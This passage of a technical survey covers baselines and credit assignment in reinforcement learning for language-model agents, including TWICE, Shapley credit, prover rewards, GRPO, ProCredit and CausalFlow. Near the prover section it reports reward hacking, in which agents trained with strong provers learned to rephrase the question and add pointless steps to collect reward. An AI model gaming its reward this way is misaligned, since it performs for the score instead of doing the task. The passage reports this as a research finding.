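*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hold chance events fixed for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader always respond the same way to the same input, so the only chance events are the model's choices of words. The paper's method, TWICE, makes those choices with Gumbel noise and labels each random number by turn, line and position within the line. To evaluate a search query, it has the agent write another query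 with new random numbers, then finishes the run with the original numbers for all later turns. The labels keep the two runs aligned even if the queries differ in length.

The alternative comes from the agent's own policy, so this is a self-baseline. As the agent becomes more consistent, the alternative is more often the same query, which makes the difference exactly zero. The share of such cases rose from 5.2% to 29.4% during training.

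Surio and colleagues prove that the average difference equals the advantage whether or not the two runs share the same chance events. Sharing them changes only the variance, which is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the repair example, the variance is 0.45 for independent pairs of runs and 0.09 for shared pairs. The restart never does better in a shared pair, since waiting works whenever the restart does. An analyst who wants a 95% chance of finding that restarting is worse needs about 29 shared pairs, or roughly 130 independent ones.

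A test of TWICE on a partly trained model used 1,036 decisions from 400 questions, with the true advantage of each decision estimated from 128 additional runs. For decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, TWICE gave the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases. The error rate was 21.7% for a method that compares each run with one independent alternative, and 31.8% for one that gives every word in a run the same credit.

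The first two figures exaggerate the benefit of sharing for a single comparison, because a tie doesn't count as a wrong sign. Among the pairs used in training, TWICE gave the right sign in 22% of cases, the wrong sign in 7% and a tie in 71%. The independent method gave the right sign in 30%, the wrong sign in 22% and a tie in 48%. In the repair example, one shared pair gives the right sign 10% of the time and otherwise ties, while one independent pair is right 28% of the time and wrong 18%. If ties in that example are settled by a coin toss, both methods are right 55% of the time. The advantage of sharing appears only when many pairs are combined, as they are in training. In an artificial search task, accuracy was 0.56 with one shared pair and 0.57 with one independent pair. With 16 pairs, it was 0.89 for shared pairs and 0.76 for independent ones.

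A small model trained with TWICE averaged 42.7% correct across seven standard tests, compared with 40.3% for the independent method and 37.4% for equal credit. Surio and colleagues also isolated the effect of sharing chance events, which the test with the skill and luck branches did not do. When they made the later random numbers independent and kept everything else the same, the score fell from 42.7% to 41.2%.

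The outcomes of paired runs are less correlated when the decision matters more. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with an advantage above 0.4 or below -0.4. A query that leads to very different documents gives the model different text to continue, so the same random numbers often select different words. This partly supports Shah's concern, although weaker correlation makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

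Surio and colleagues also present their method as answering whether this particular run would have succeeded with a different query. They have better grounds for this than an engineer examining a failed service, because their random numbers are recorded and can be reused. But the answer still depends on how the program assigns those numbers to words. If it goes by a word's position in the whole run instead of by turn and line, a longer query changes the random number that each later word gets. The probabilities of the model's behaviour and the average credit are the same under both systems, but counting from the start of the run lowers the average correlation between paired outcomes from 0.57 to 0.29. The same query in the same run may therefore count as decisive under one system and irrelevant under the other.

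## When does the same action switch between helpful and harmful?

How a baseline treats chance events changes the credit in a single run but not the average over many runs. The averages still differ between baselines, because baselines also vary in the alternative, the continuation and the treatment of other steps. The table compares the restart's average scores. The patch is the only other step in the plan, so how a baseline treats it also determines the continuation.

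| Alternative to the restart | Continuation | Treatment of the patch | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Patch | Kept | −0.10 |
| Wait | Nothing | Removed | +0.30 |
| Restore | Patch | Kept | −0.30 |
| Restore | Nothing | Removed | −0.40 |
| Reinstall | Patch | Kept | +0.50 |
| Reinstall | Nothing | Removed | +0.40 |
| Restore 80%, restart 20% | Patch | Kept | −0.24 |
| Restart 50%, reinstall 50% | Patch | Kept | +0.25 |
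| Random | Patch | Kept | +0.025 |
| Wait | Patch or nothing | Shapley average | +0.10 |
| Restore | Patch or nothing | Shapley average | −0.35 |
| Reinstall | Patch or nothing | Shapley average | +0.45 |
| Random | Patch or random | Shapley average | +0.0375 |
| Wait | Nothing, or the agent decides again | Shapley average | +0.40 |

Nine of the fourteen scores are positive and five are negative. These counts mean little, because listing more alternatives that are worse than restarting would add positive scores. But the signs follow a few simple rules.

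### Which actions can have either sign

Suppose the continuation is fixed, and write B for the amount that the baseline subtracts:

credit(a) = Q(a) − B

The baseline B is a weighted average of action values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. The best action therefore never scores below zero, and the worst never scores above zero. An action whose value is strictly between theirs scores above zero if all the weight is on the worst action, and below zero if all the weight is on the best.

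If a patch follows, restoring the backup can't count as harmful and reinstalling can't count as helpful, but waiting and restarting can each be either, depending on the baseline. The baseline doesn't have to be extreme for the sign to change. The restart scores exactly zero against a policy that waits five times in six and otherwise reinstalls, and it counts as harmful if the policy waits slightly more often.

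The proof requires every alternative to be available. Chess doesn't allow a player to pass, so even the best legal move can score below zero against an imaginary pass. The proof also requires the same later actions on both sides of the comparison. An analyst who compares restoring and then doing nothing (0.80) with restoring and then patching (0.90) would give restoring a credit of −0.10 against itself.

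Explanations of a neural network's predictions also depend on the baseline. Here the baseline is a reference input, and each feature of the actual input gets credit for moving the prediction away from the one the network makes for the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeats one such analysis with a different reference and obtains a different picture of which variables matter. "Neither picture is wrong", the paper concludes, because the network and the method are the same and only the question differs. It adds that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the reference.

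### The ranking within one situation

If two actions are available in the same situation and the continuation is fixed, B cancels out of the difference between their scores:

credit(a) − credit(b) = Q(a) − Q(b)

The choice of alternative moves the zero point, which can change whether an action counts as helpful or harmful, but it can't change the order of the actions or the gaps between them. In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), for example, comparing against an empty message shifts the credit of every message at a decision point equally.

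This holds only if B is the same for every action, which it isn't if each action is compared only with the other actions the agent might have taken. Suppose an agent waits 70% of the time, reinstalls 25% and restores 5%, and always patches afterwards. Its average outcome is 0.56, so restoring has an advantage of +0.34 and waiting +0.14. But the alternatives to waiting are mostly reinstalls and average only 0.23, so compared with them waiting scores +0.47. The alternatives to restoring average 0.54, so restoring scores +0.36 and ranks below waiting, even though it leads to a better outcome.

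Excluding the actual action from the baseline divides its advantage by the probability of choosing a different action. This preserves the sign but scales up some scores more than others. If all the actions are equally likely, the factor is the same for each and their ranking stays the same.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents, and warn about a more general version of this problem. They point out that choosing the alternative after seeing the actual action can make a bad decision look good, so their method draws the alternative using only what was known before the action. They define credit by the same formula as above, and describe the result as relative to "two moving parts", the mix of alternatives and the continuation.

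### The ranking of actions at different steps

The cancellation fails when the actions belong to different steps, because the baseline may subtract a different amount at each step. In the repair plan, the restart with a patch to follow and the patch after a restart both have an action value of 0.60, since both lead to the outcome of the whole plan. Their ranking therefore depends entirely on what the baseline subtracts.

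| Alternatives at steps 1 and 2 | Subtracted at step 1 | Subtracted at step 2 | Restart | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait; nothing | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Reinstall; nothing | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Random; random | 0.575 | 0.50 | +0.025 | +0.10 |
| Restart or reinstall equally often; patch | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 | 0 |

The patch ranks above the restart in the first and third rows and below it in the other two. Changing the baseline also redistributed credit among the steps in the key-and-door grid world.

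*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from mathematical problem-solving. A search program keeps two partial solutions, has a language model propose three next steps for each, and again keeps only the best two of the extended solutions. If it ranks them by action value, it may keep a step that lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.05 and discard one that raised it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a more promising partial solution.

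Setlur and colleagues see this as a fault, since action values mix the quality of a step with how promising the earlier steps were. But the solution the program kept had the better chance of success, so ranking by action value makes sense if the search is about to end. The advantage matters more if there is time to develop the weaker solution further. Their method adds a multiple of the advantage to the action value.

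### A different continuation can reverse the order

A change of continuation can reverse the ranking even within a situation, because it changes the action values themselves. Suppose a patch follows with probability q. Then

Q(wait) = 0.10 + 0.60 × q
Q(restart) = 0.40 + 0.20 × q

Waiting and restarting are equally good at q = 0.75. Waiting is better if the patch is more likely than that, and restarting is better if it is less likely. Restoring is the best action and reinstalling the worst for every value of q.

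Continuations matter in practice when one language model writes a step of a solution and another finishes it. In another example from Setlur and colleagues, a very capable model reaches the right answer from both a correct and an incorrect step, so both steps score zero. If the solution is finished by a different model that succeeds only from the correct step, the two steps get different scores.

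Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how much the choice of finishing model matters. They labelled a step in a mathematical solution as correct if at least one of several continuations sampled from the finishing model reached the right answer, and compared these labels with human judgements. Across seven finishing models, the F1 score, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.521 to 0.698. A small model specialised in mathematics scored highest, and the three larger general-purpose models scored lowest.

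Xie and colleagues regard this variation as noise, because they think a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who finishes the solution. That is right for correctness, but credit measures a step's effect on the final answer. An error that the next writer will certainly notice and fix does little damage to that answer, so a score near zero may be accurate.

The remedy is to have a language model look for continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and to count those as failures. In effect, this replaces the continuation with one that never repairs the error. With one judging model, the F1 scores rose to between 0.680 and 0.731, and the finishing models differed much less. With a larger judge, the scores ranged from 0.634 to 0.732.

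### When Shapley and leave-one-out credit disagree

The Shapley value averages a step's contribution over different settings of the other steps, so its sign can differ from that of a score that uses only one setting. In a two-step plan, let d be what a step adds when the other step is at its default, and e what it adds when the other step keeps its actual action. The leave-one-out credit is e, and the Shapley value is (d + e) / 2. These have opposite signs exactly when d and e have opposite signs and d is larger in absolute value. For the restart, d is +0.30 and e is −0.10, so its leave-one-out credit is −0.10 and its Shapley value is +0.10.

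An action can also have positive leave-one-out credit and a negative Shapley value. Suppose a server with a failing disk has a 0.80 chance of lasting the weekend if nobody touches it. Replacing the disk while the server is running reduces the chance to 0.50, and shutting the server down without replacing the disk reduces it to 0.10. Doing both raises it to 0.90. The shutdown has a leave-one-out credit of +0.40, because the chance would have been only 0.50 if the disk had been replaced without it. But the shutdown alone lowers the chance by 0.70, so its Shapley value, the average of these two effects, is −0.15.

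If two steps don't interfere, then d = e, so the measures agree. In a longer plan, the measures can't have opposite signs if the step's contribution has the same sign in every coalition, because the Shapley value is a weighted average of those contributions.

Changing the default action can also flip the sign, even if the change is at a different step from the one being scored. Suppose waiting is still the default at step 1, but the company routinely patches every failed service, so patching is the default at step 2. The restart is then always followed by a patch, and its Shapley value drops from +0.10 to −0.10. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* makes the related point that Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which of several versions of the Shapley value to use when explaining predictions.

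In two comparisons from 2026, leave-one-out credit falls to zero or produces ties, but does not change sign. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three language-model agents receive Shapley credits of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out credits of 0, 8 and 0. The first agent gets no leave-one-out credit because the others cover its work.

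*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", written instructions that guide an agent through a type of task. The researchers divided three skills into 9 to 11 blocks of text each and ran every combination of blocks, deleting the rest. Leave-one-out credit left many blocks tied, while the Shapley value separated them. A block of code on when to try a different machine in a scheduling problem scored +0.1155, and a remark on the causes of a formatting problem in Word scored −0.0194. Each combination ran on only three tasks, so the negative score is weak evidence that the remark did any harm.

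To check the rankings, Liu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked blocks and found that success fell fastest under the Shapley ranking. The check somewhat favours that ranking because it averages success over all the remaining combinations, much as the Shapley value does. Both the check and the scores also use deletion as the default. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that when researchers test attribution methods by removing features, the order of the methods depends heavily on what replaces those features.

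A larger comparison comes close to measuring d and e separately. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) scored the documents a search agent read while answering questions. They gave each document alone to a language model and measured how much the model's answer improved. They also deleted the document from the agent's run, let the agent continue from there, and combined the changes in the agent's answer, next search and number of turns.

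The two scores were almost unrelated across 23,322 observations (rank correlation −0.026). About 36% of the documents helped only according to the deletion test, and about 2% helped only when given alone. For a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, a passage that named the governor but not the party was useless alone, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search.

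These figures don't show that a third of the documents changed from harmful to helpful, because "not helpful" usually meant no effect. Only 3.3% of the documents helped when given alone, since most held just part of an answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that two unrelated scores with these overall rates would produce almost the same 36%. The two tests also measure different outcomes. Deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better on average, so some of the apparent help may be chance variation between runs.

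### A range test

These results suggest a way to check a claim that an action helped. For a fixed continuation, an evaluator lists the admissible baselines, those someone could reasonably defend for the purpose at hand, and finds the lowest and highest values of B that they subtract. The action is helpful without qualification if its action value is above the highest, and harmful without qualification if it is below the lowest. If the action value lies within the range, the claim needs a stated baseline. If several continuations are admissible, an unqualified verdict has to be the same for each.

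Suppose the admissible alternatives at step 1 are waiting, reinstalling and any mix of the two. If a patch follows, B ranges from 0.10 to 0.70, so restoring, at 0.90, is helpful, but restarting, at 0.60, falls within the range. If nothing follows, B ranges from 0 to 0.10 and both actions are helpful. Restoring therefore counts as helpful whether or not a patch follows, but restarting counts as helpful only if nothing follows.

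The test depends heavily on the list of admissible alternatives. If the list includes every available action, B can take any value from the lowest action value to the highest, so no action lies outside the range. We can then conclude only that the best action is never harmful and the worst is never helpful. Stronger claims require a reason to exclude some alternatives, for example that nobody would have reinstalled a service that might recover by itself.

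Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, developed a similar test for predictions. The SHAP score is a Shapley value that credits each feature of an input, replacing missing features with draws from an assumed data distribution. Cifuentes and colleagues let that distribution vary within a region and look for each feature's lowest and highest scores. For yes-or-no features that vary independently, they prove that both extremes occur at corners of the region. Checking the corners is still slow when there are many features, because each additional feature doubles the number of corners.

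One experiment tested this on California housing data with eight features, and so 256 corners. It estimated the distribution from repeated samples of the data. Even when each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of features depended on the choice of distribution in 10 of the 20 cases. With samples of 6.4%, the top three changed in 4 of the 20. The experiment counted changes in rank, not in sign.

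More data narrows the range in their setting because there is a true distribution to estimate, but it can't narrow a range that comes from the choice of baseline, since the baselines would still differ even if we knew every probability exactly.

For Shapley values, we can test whether a step's contribution is positive in every coalition under every admissible default. If it is, the Shapley value is also positive under all of those defaults. The patch passes this test when its default is doing nothing, because it adds 0.60 after waiting, 0.20 after a restart, and 0.10 after a restore or a reinstall. The restart fails even with waiting as the only default, because its contribution is negative once the patch is in place.

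## Does the choice of baseline change what an agent learns?

Several of the methods described so far use credit to train agents. In the most common kind of training, many baselines lead an agent to learn the same thing on average, even when they assign an action credit of opposite sign. This may be surprising, because an agent that gets −0.10 for the restart should presumably learn to avoid it, and one that gets +0.30 should learn to repeat it.

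### Subtracting the same amount from every action

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by changing its policy directly. The policy has a number, called a logit, for each action in each situation, and a higher logit makes the action more likely. After the agent acts, the training program scores the action and shifts the logits in proportion to the score, making the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

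If the score is the action value minus some number b, the average update in a situation is

Σ π(a) × (Q(a) − b) × ∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇log π(a) is the gradient of its logarithm, the direction of change that raises it fastest. The part that contains b is

b × Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average update is therefore the same for every b that doesn't depend on the agent's action, even if b depends on the situation. Ronald Williams introduced this argument in 1992, and Richard Sutton and colleagues clarified it in 1999.

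In the repair example, suppose the agent picks its action at step 1 at random and then always patches. With the softmax, the usual rule for turning logits into probabilities, the restart's logit moves by 0.75 times the score when the agent restarts and by −0.25 times the score when it takes any other action. Each row of the table multiplies this change by 0.25, the probability of the action.

| Action taken | Outcome | Effect on the restart's logit, subtracting 0 | Subtracting 0.70 (waiting) |
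|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 | −0.04375 | 0 |
| Restart | 0.60 | +0.11250 | −0.01875 |
| Restore | 0.90 | −0.05625 | −0.01250 |
| Reinstall | 0.10 | −0.00625 | +0.03750 |
| Total | | +0.00625 | +0.00625 |

With waiting as the baseline, the restart scores −0.10, so the update lowers the restart's logit whenever the agent restarts. But reinstalling scores −0.60, and making it less likely moves probability to the other three actions, including the restart. The average update to the restart's logit is +0.00625 in both columns, which is the restart's probability times its advantage under a self-baseline, 0.25 × 0.025. The average update depends on how the action compares with the agent's own average, whatever constant the program subtracts. Once the agent improves enough for that average to pass 0.60, the restart's logit starts to fall in both columns.

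The argument applies to all baselines that differ only in the alternative action they use, whether that is a default action, a random one or another policy's choice at the current step. It also applies to COMA, which subtracts an average that doesn't depend on the action the agent took. The offset between an empty message and a Reasoner's usual messages, which Chen and colleagues call a bias, drops out of the average update in the same way.

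The noise does depend on b. In a single run, the service either comes back or stays down, so individual updates scatter widely around their average. The variance for the restart's logit is 0.111 if the program subtracts nothing, 0.047 if it subtracts 0.70 and 0.045 if it subtracts the agent's average of 0.575. The average update stands two standard errors above zero after about 11,400 runs in the first case, 4,900 in the second and 4,600 in the third. A badly chosen baseline can be worse than none. Subtracting 2, for example, raises the variance to 0.417. The baseline can therefore still affect how well an agent learns from a limited number of runs.

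The proof fails if the baseline b depends on the action being scored. For example, the agent from the discussion of rankings waits 70% of the time, reinstalls 25% and restores 5%. Scoring each action only against the alternatives raises the average update to the logit for waiting from 0.098 to 0.193 and lowers the update for restoring from 0.017 to 0.008. The agent therefore strengthens its habit of waiting about twice as fast and moves towards restoring, the better action, about half as fast. Leaving a run's own result out of an average over several runs is harmless, because the agent chose its actions in the other runs independently.

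GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average result from each run's result and divides by the group's standard deviation. Unlike the subtraction, the division gives extra weight to tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves, because their results vary least.

### Does the same hold for Shapley credit?

Li and colleagues state a similar result for the Shapley value, which they call gradient equivalence. According to their lemma, replacing the outcome with the Shapley credit φ(t) of each step t leaves the average update unchanged, whichever baseline policy supplies the replacement actions:

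E[Σ φ(t) × ∇log π(a_t)] = E[outcome × Σ ∇log π(a_t)]

The proof starts from efficiency, the property that the credits of a run add up to its outcome minus the outcome of a comparison run in which the baseline policy chose every action. The comparison run's actions are drawn separately, so once we know the situation at a given step, the comparison outcome is independent of the agent's action there. It therefore drops out, as other such terms do.

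This argument shows only that the average update stays the same if the program scores every action with the run's total credit. In the lemma, the program instead scores each action with its own credit, and in that form the lemma can fail.

Suppose the agent can only wait, restart or reinstall at step 1, and always patches at step 2. Waiting is best, with a 0.70 chance of success. But if the defaults are waiting at step 1 and doing nothing at step 2, waiting has a Shapley value of 0 and restarting has +0.10. An agent that learned from each step's own credit would come to prefer restarting, which has a 0.60 chance of success. The default at step 2 causes this because it gives half the weight in the restart's credit to the case where no patch follows, which never happens with this agent.

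Training with a self-baseline, as Li and colleagues do, moves the agent in the right direction. Under their rule for altered runs, an action's expected credit is its ordinary advantage times a factor that is the same for every action in the situation. If the agent has four equally likely first steps, the factor is 1 at step 1 and 0.625 at step 2. The factor falls because replacing the first step often takes the run into a different situation, where the observed second action no longer applies. The agent therefore learns later steps more slowly. In a neural network, whose weights affect many situations at once, this could also change the balance between situations.

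Li and colleagues' training program also adds credit from later steps to each action's score, which brings it closer to the case their proof covers. They further claim that the policy with the highest total credit has the best outcome, but this holds only if the baseline policy is fixed. If the baseline changes along with the agent, the expected total credit is zero for every policy, so no policy ranks above another. Holding the baseline policy fixed during each update avoids the problem.

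### Letting another policy finish

A different continuation can also be deliberate. In their work on mathematical problem-solving, Setlur and colleagues score each step of a solution partly by how much it changes a second policy's chance of reaching the right answer. They call this second policy the prover. The score of a step is

Q_agent(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)

The first term is the expected outcome if the agent finishes the solution itself, and the second is the step's advantage with the prover as the reference policy. α sets the weight of the second term.

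An agent can't usefully serve as its own prover. The score would then be (1 + α) × Q − α × V, and V doesn't affect the average update because it depends only on the situation. That average would point in the same direction as before and only be 1 + α times as large.

With a different prover, the value of the present situation still cancels out, so the prover's choice at this step doesn't affect what the agent learns, but its later actions do. Suppose the agent in the repair example patches at step 2 but the prover does nothing. Before the prover's value is subtracted, waiting scores 0.70 + 0.10 × α and the restart scores 0.60 + 0.40 × α. If α is greater than one third, training favours the restart, even though waiting works better when followed by the agent's own patch.

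The choice of prover can change what the agent learns because each step gets credit only for its own progress. If a step also received the prover's advantages for all later steps, the intermediate values would cancel, as in the performance difference lemma. On average, the sum would be the outcome minus the prover's value of the present situation, so the prover would not affect the direction of learning. Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by taking the situations from the previous version of the agent's policy, so an action gets no prover credit for the situations it leads to.

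### Which provers help?

A prover's success rate has to differ between the agent's good steps and its bad ones. A very strong prover succeeds after either kind and a very weak one fails after both, so neither can separate them. Setlur and colleagues add that the prover's advantages must not conflict too much with the agent's own. In a simplified setting with exactly known values, they prove a lower bound on the agent's improvement from one update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the agent might take, and falls if the prover's and agent's advantages point in opposite directions.

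One way to make a prover of adjustable strength is to let the agent make N attempts and keep the best. If the agent's chance of success from some point is q and the prover can recognise a correct solution, its chance is 1 − (1 − q)^N. A step that raises the agent's chance from q₁ to q₂ therefore earns

(1 − q₁)^N − (1 − q₂)^N

| Agent's chance before and after the step | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
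| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the prover four attempts makes the first step's effect on success easier to see, but with 64 attempts the prover almost always succeeds even without the step. On a harder problem, 64 attempts work better. The prover's chance of success always rises with the agent's, so a best-of-N prover can change the size of the gap between two steps in the same situation but can't reverse their order.

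Setlur and colleagues tested provers on Gemma language models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters, using competition mathematics problems. When the smallest model searched for solutions, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27B model searched more effectively with the 9B model as its prover than with itself, so a stronger prover was not always better.

Across the three models, search guided by the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one a trained checker rated highest. In reinforcement learning, the combined score improved accuracy by more than 6% over rewards for the final answer alone, and needed roughly a fifth to a sixth as much training data. The smallest model was the best prover for both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter agent. Both agents soon became stronger than this prover, but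 they continued to improve.

When the reward was the prover's action value with nothing subtracted, agents trained with strong provers learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still succeed after a pointless step, so each such step earns a reward close to 1, and an agent can collect more reward by adding steps. Subtraction matters here because rewards add up across steps. The amount subtracted at a later step depends on the state that earlier actions led to and on how many steps the agent takes, so it doesn't cancel out of the update for those earlier actions.

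### Measuring progress with the agent's own policy

Later work obtained large gains without a separate prover. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's answer into segments and has the current model finish the answer several times from each boundary. A segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end, which estimates the segment's advantage under a self-baseline.

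By the argument above, these credits and the final outcome give the same average update, so any benefit of the credits themselves should come from less noise. The final outcome reflects luck in everything the model writes after a segment, and averaging several completions removes much of that luck. Segment boundaries can be fairly far apart. Guo and colleagues placed them by counting the words or word fragments to which the model had given a low probability, because the answer could most easily have changed at those points. A boundary after every second such point worked only slightly better than one after every fifth, while one after every hundredth was much worse.

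On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 56.7% accuracy with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Part of the gain came from a separate change, applying the updates only at the low-probability points. That change alone raised GRPO to 53.6%, and segment credit alone raised it to 55.0%. By Shapley value, segment credit accounts for 6.2 points of the 11-point gain and the other change for 4.8. In a test of longer reasoning on the MATH500 problems, a variant of the method scored 73.6% and GRPO 62.0% under a short limit on answer length. Under a much longer limit, the scores were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.0%. The paper doesn't compare the method with prover rewards.

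Neither approach can learn anything from a policy that never succeeds, as the last row of the prover table indicates. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle in which a language model must find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. Their starting model never found one. They trained it with their own versions of four methods, including prover rewards and a method that estimates each step's advantage from the model's own completions, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. All four worked on a network with three short branches, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

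Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied provers that could solve the hard puzzle, based on models with about 65% and 85% accuracy. These provers gave steps a non-zero advantage about 50% and 60% of the time early in training, but the agent still learned nothing useful and often repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' advantages were too different from the agent's. This is hard to check because an agent that never succeeds has measured advantages of zero, so there is nothing to compare with the provers' advantages. The provers may also have been too strong. They used the best of four attempts, which would succeed about 98% of the time if each attempt had a 65% chance on every puzzle.

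Changing the credit had failed, but the model learned to solve the hard puzzles from the final result alone when half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five points. Other easy puzzles didn't help. When they had only two branches, for instance, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer.

### Reading progress from the state of the task

An agent that never finishes a task may still complete part of it. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this partial progress directly, without estimating what any policy would do next. Its tasks come with automatic checks that decide whether the agent succeeded. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and defines progress as the fraction of initially failing checks that now pass.

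In one example, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. The task has three checks, so an agent that moves the alarm and switches off one of the others has made two thirds of the possible progress, while an agent that only reads the list has made none. Both fail, so GRPO treats them alike. Among the training groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9% of the smallest model's groups and 38.6% of the middle model's contained differences in progress.

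Each turn's reward is c times its change in progress, with c set to 0.5. The turn's score has two parts. One compares the whole run with other attempts at the same task. The other is based on the return from that turn onwards:

outcome + c × (final progress − progress before the turn)

Subtracting the progress made before a turn leaves the average update unchanged, because that progress doesn't depend on the present action. Final progress still counts toward the action's credit, so the agent is still rewarded for completing part of a task it can't finish. A successful run still scores higher than any failed one, so the best policies for a solvable task stay the same.

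Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. On the standard test, the models trained with ProCredit completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of tasks, from smallest to largest. The best method that used only final outcomes reached 67.5%, 77.0% and 78.5%. ProCredit also led on a second test, which included unfamiliar apps. In another environment it beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but that test had only 21 tasks, so the difference is less than one task on average.

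A version of GRPO that added final progress to each run's score did 2.2 to 6.1 points worse than ProCredit on the standard test. The paper concludes that the gain comes from crediting progress to the turn where it occurs. Since subtracting earlier progress can't change the average update, the timing should help mainly by reducing noise. ProCredit also gives final results extra weight that the simpler version lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

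Two other variants did change the average update. One gradually removed a turn's own progress from the credit for later words in that turn, and the amount removed depends on the action. The smallest model's completion rate fell by 8.3 points, while the largest model did about equally well with or without the change. The other variant discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, which favours shorter runs. The two smaller models learned to finish in 9% and 20% fewer turns than with GRPO, but completion rates fell by about 3 points for the smallest model and 13 for the largest.

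ProCredit needs tasks whose checks can pass one after another. The repair example has only one check, whether the service is running. If the service comes back only after the last step, the restart and the patch receive the same credit.

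## Which baseline suits which purpose, and is any of them neutral?

The purpose of a comparison largely determines its baseline. A score that helps a programmer train an agent may be useless to a manager deciding whether to keep it. The table matches six purposes to baselines, using as its example the agent that restarted the service and then patched it.

| Purpose | Alternative | Continuation | Score |
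|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next action | Best other action (restore) | What will really follow (patch) | Restart −0.30 |
| Improve a policy | The agent's usual mix (restore 80%, restart 20%) | The agent's own policy (patch) | Restart −0.24 |
| Decide whether to use the agent | What happens without it (a technician restores) | The technician's next step (patch) | Whole plan −0.30 |
| Measure skill | One outside policy for all agents (wait) | The same policy (nothing) | Whole plan +0.50 |
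| Share a total among steps | A default for each step (wait; nothing) | Average over orders | Restart +0.10, patch +0.40 |
| Find the step behind a failure | A repaired step (restore) | The agent's later steps (patch) | Restart −0.30 |

Someone choosing the next action needs to judge each option by what will actually follow it, because a plan the agent won't carry out is irrelevant. Comparing an action with the best alternative shows how much is gained or lost by choosing it.

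For improving a policy, the sign of a self-baseline score has a direct practical meaning. Suppose the agent moves a small share ε of its choices at this step to action a, and makes room by choosing everything else in its usual mix slightly less often. Its expected outcome becomes

(1 − ε) × V + ε × Q(a) = V + ε × A(a)

A positive advantage over this baseline means that choosing the action more often would help. A person deciding which habits to change needs this baseline, although a training program can use others.

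A manager deciding whether to use the agent needs to know what would happen without it, which may differ from what happens when it does nothing. Suppose a technician would restore the backup and patch the service if there were no agent, but stays away whenever the agent is on duty. The plan then scores 0.60 − 0.10 = +0.50 compared with an idle agent, but 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 compared with no agent.

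To measure skill, a tester can compare every agent with the same outside policy on the same failures. The policy's expected outcome then cancels out when the tester subtracts one agent's total from another's. An agent that restores and patches beats one that restarts and patches by 0.30, whichever outside policy the tester picks. The choice of policy matters only when the tester claims that an agent is skilled without comparing it with another agent.

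A team dividing a bonus can use either Shapley credit or advantages against a single reference policy, since both add up to the total. Shapley credit suits people who see no reason to assign the interaction between two steps to the later one.

### A repaired step as the alternative

An engineer investigating a failure wants to know which step to fix, so the natural baseline is a corrected version of the step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies this baseline to failed runs of language-model agents. For each step before the final one, a language model receives the earlier steps, the step itself and a description of the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The program inserts each correction and recomputes the rest of the run. A step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the successful correction closest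 to the original wording.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The table compares it with the better of two rival methods, in which the model criticises its answer and then writes a new one.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | Better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Hard questions with web search (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% | 17.3% |
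| Medical questions with web search (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% | 6.7% |

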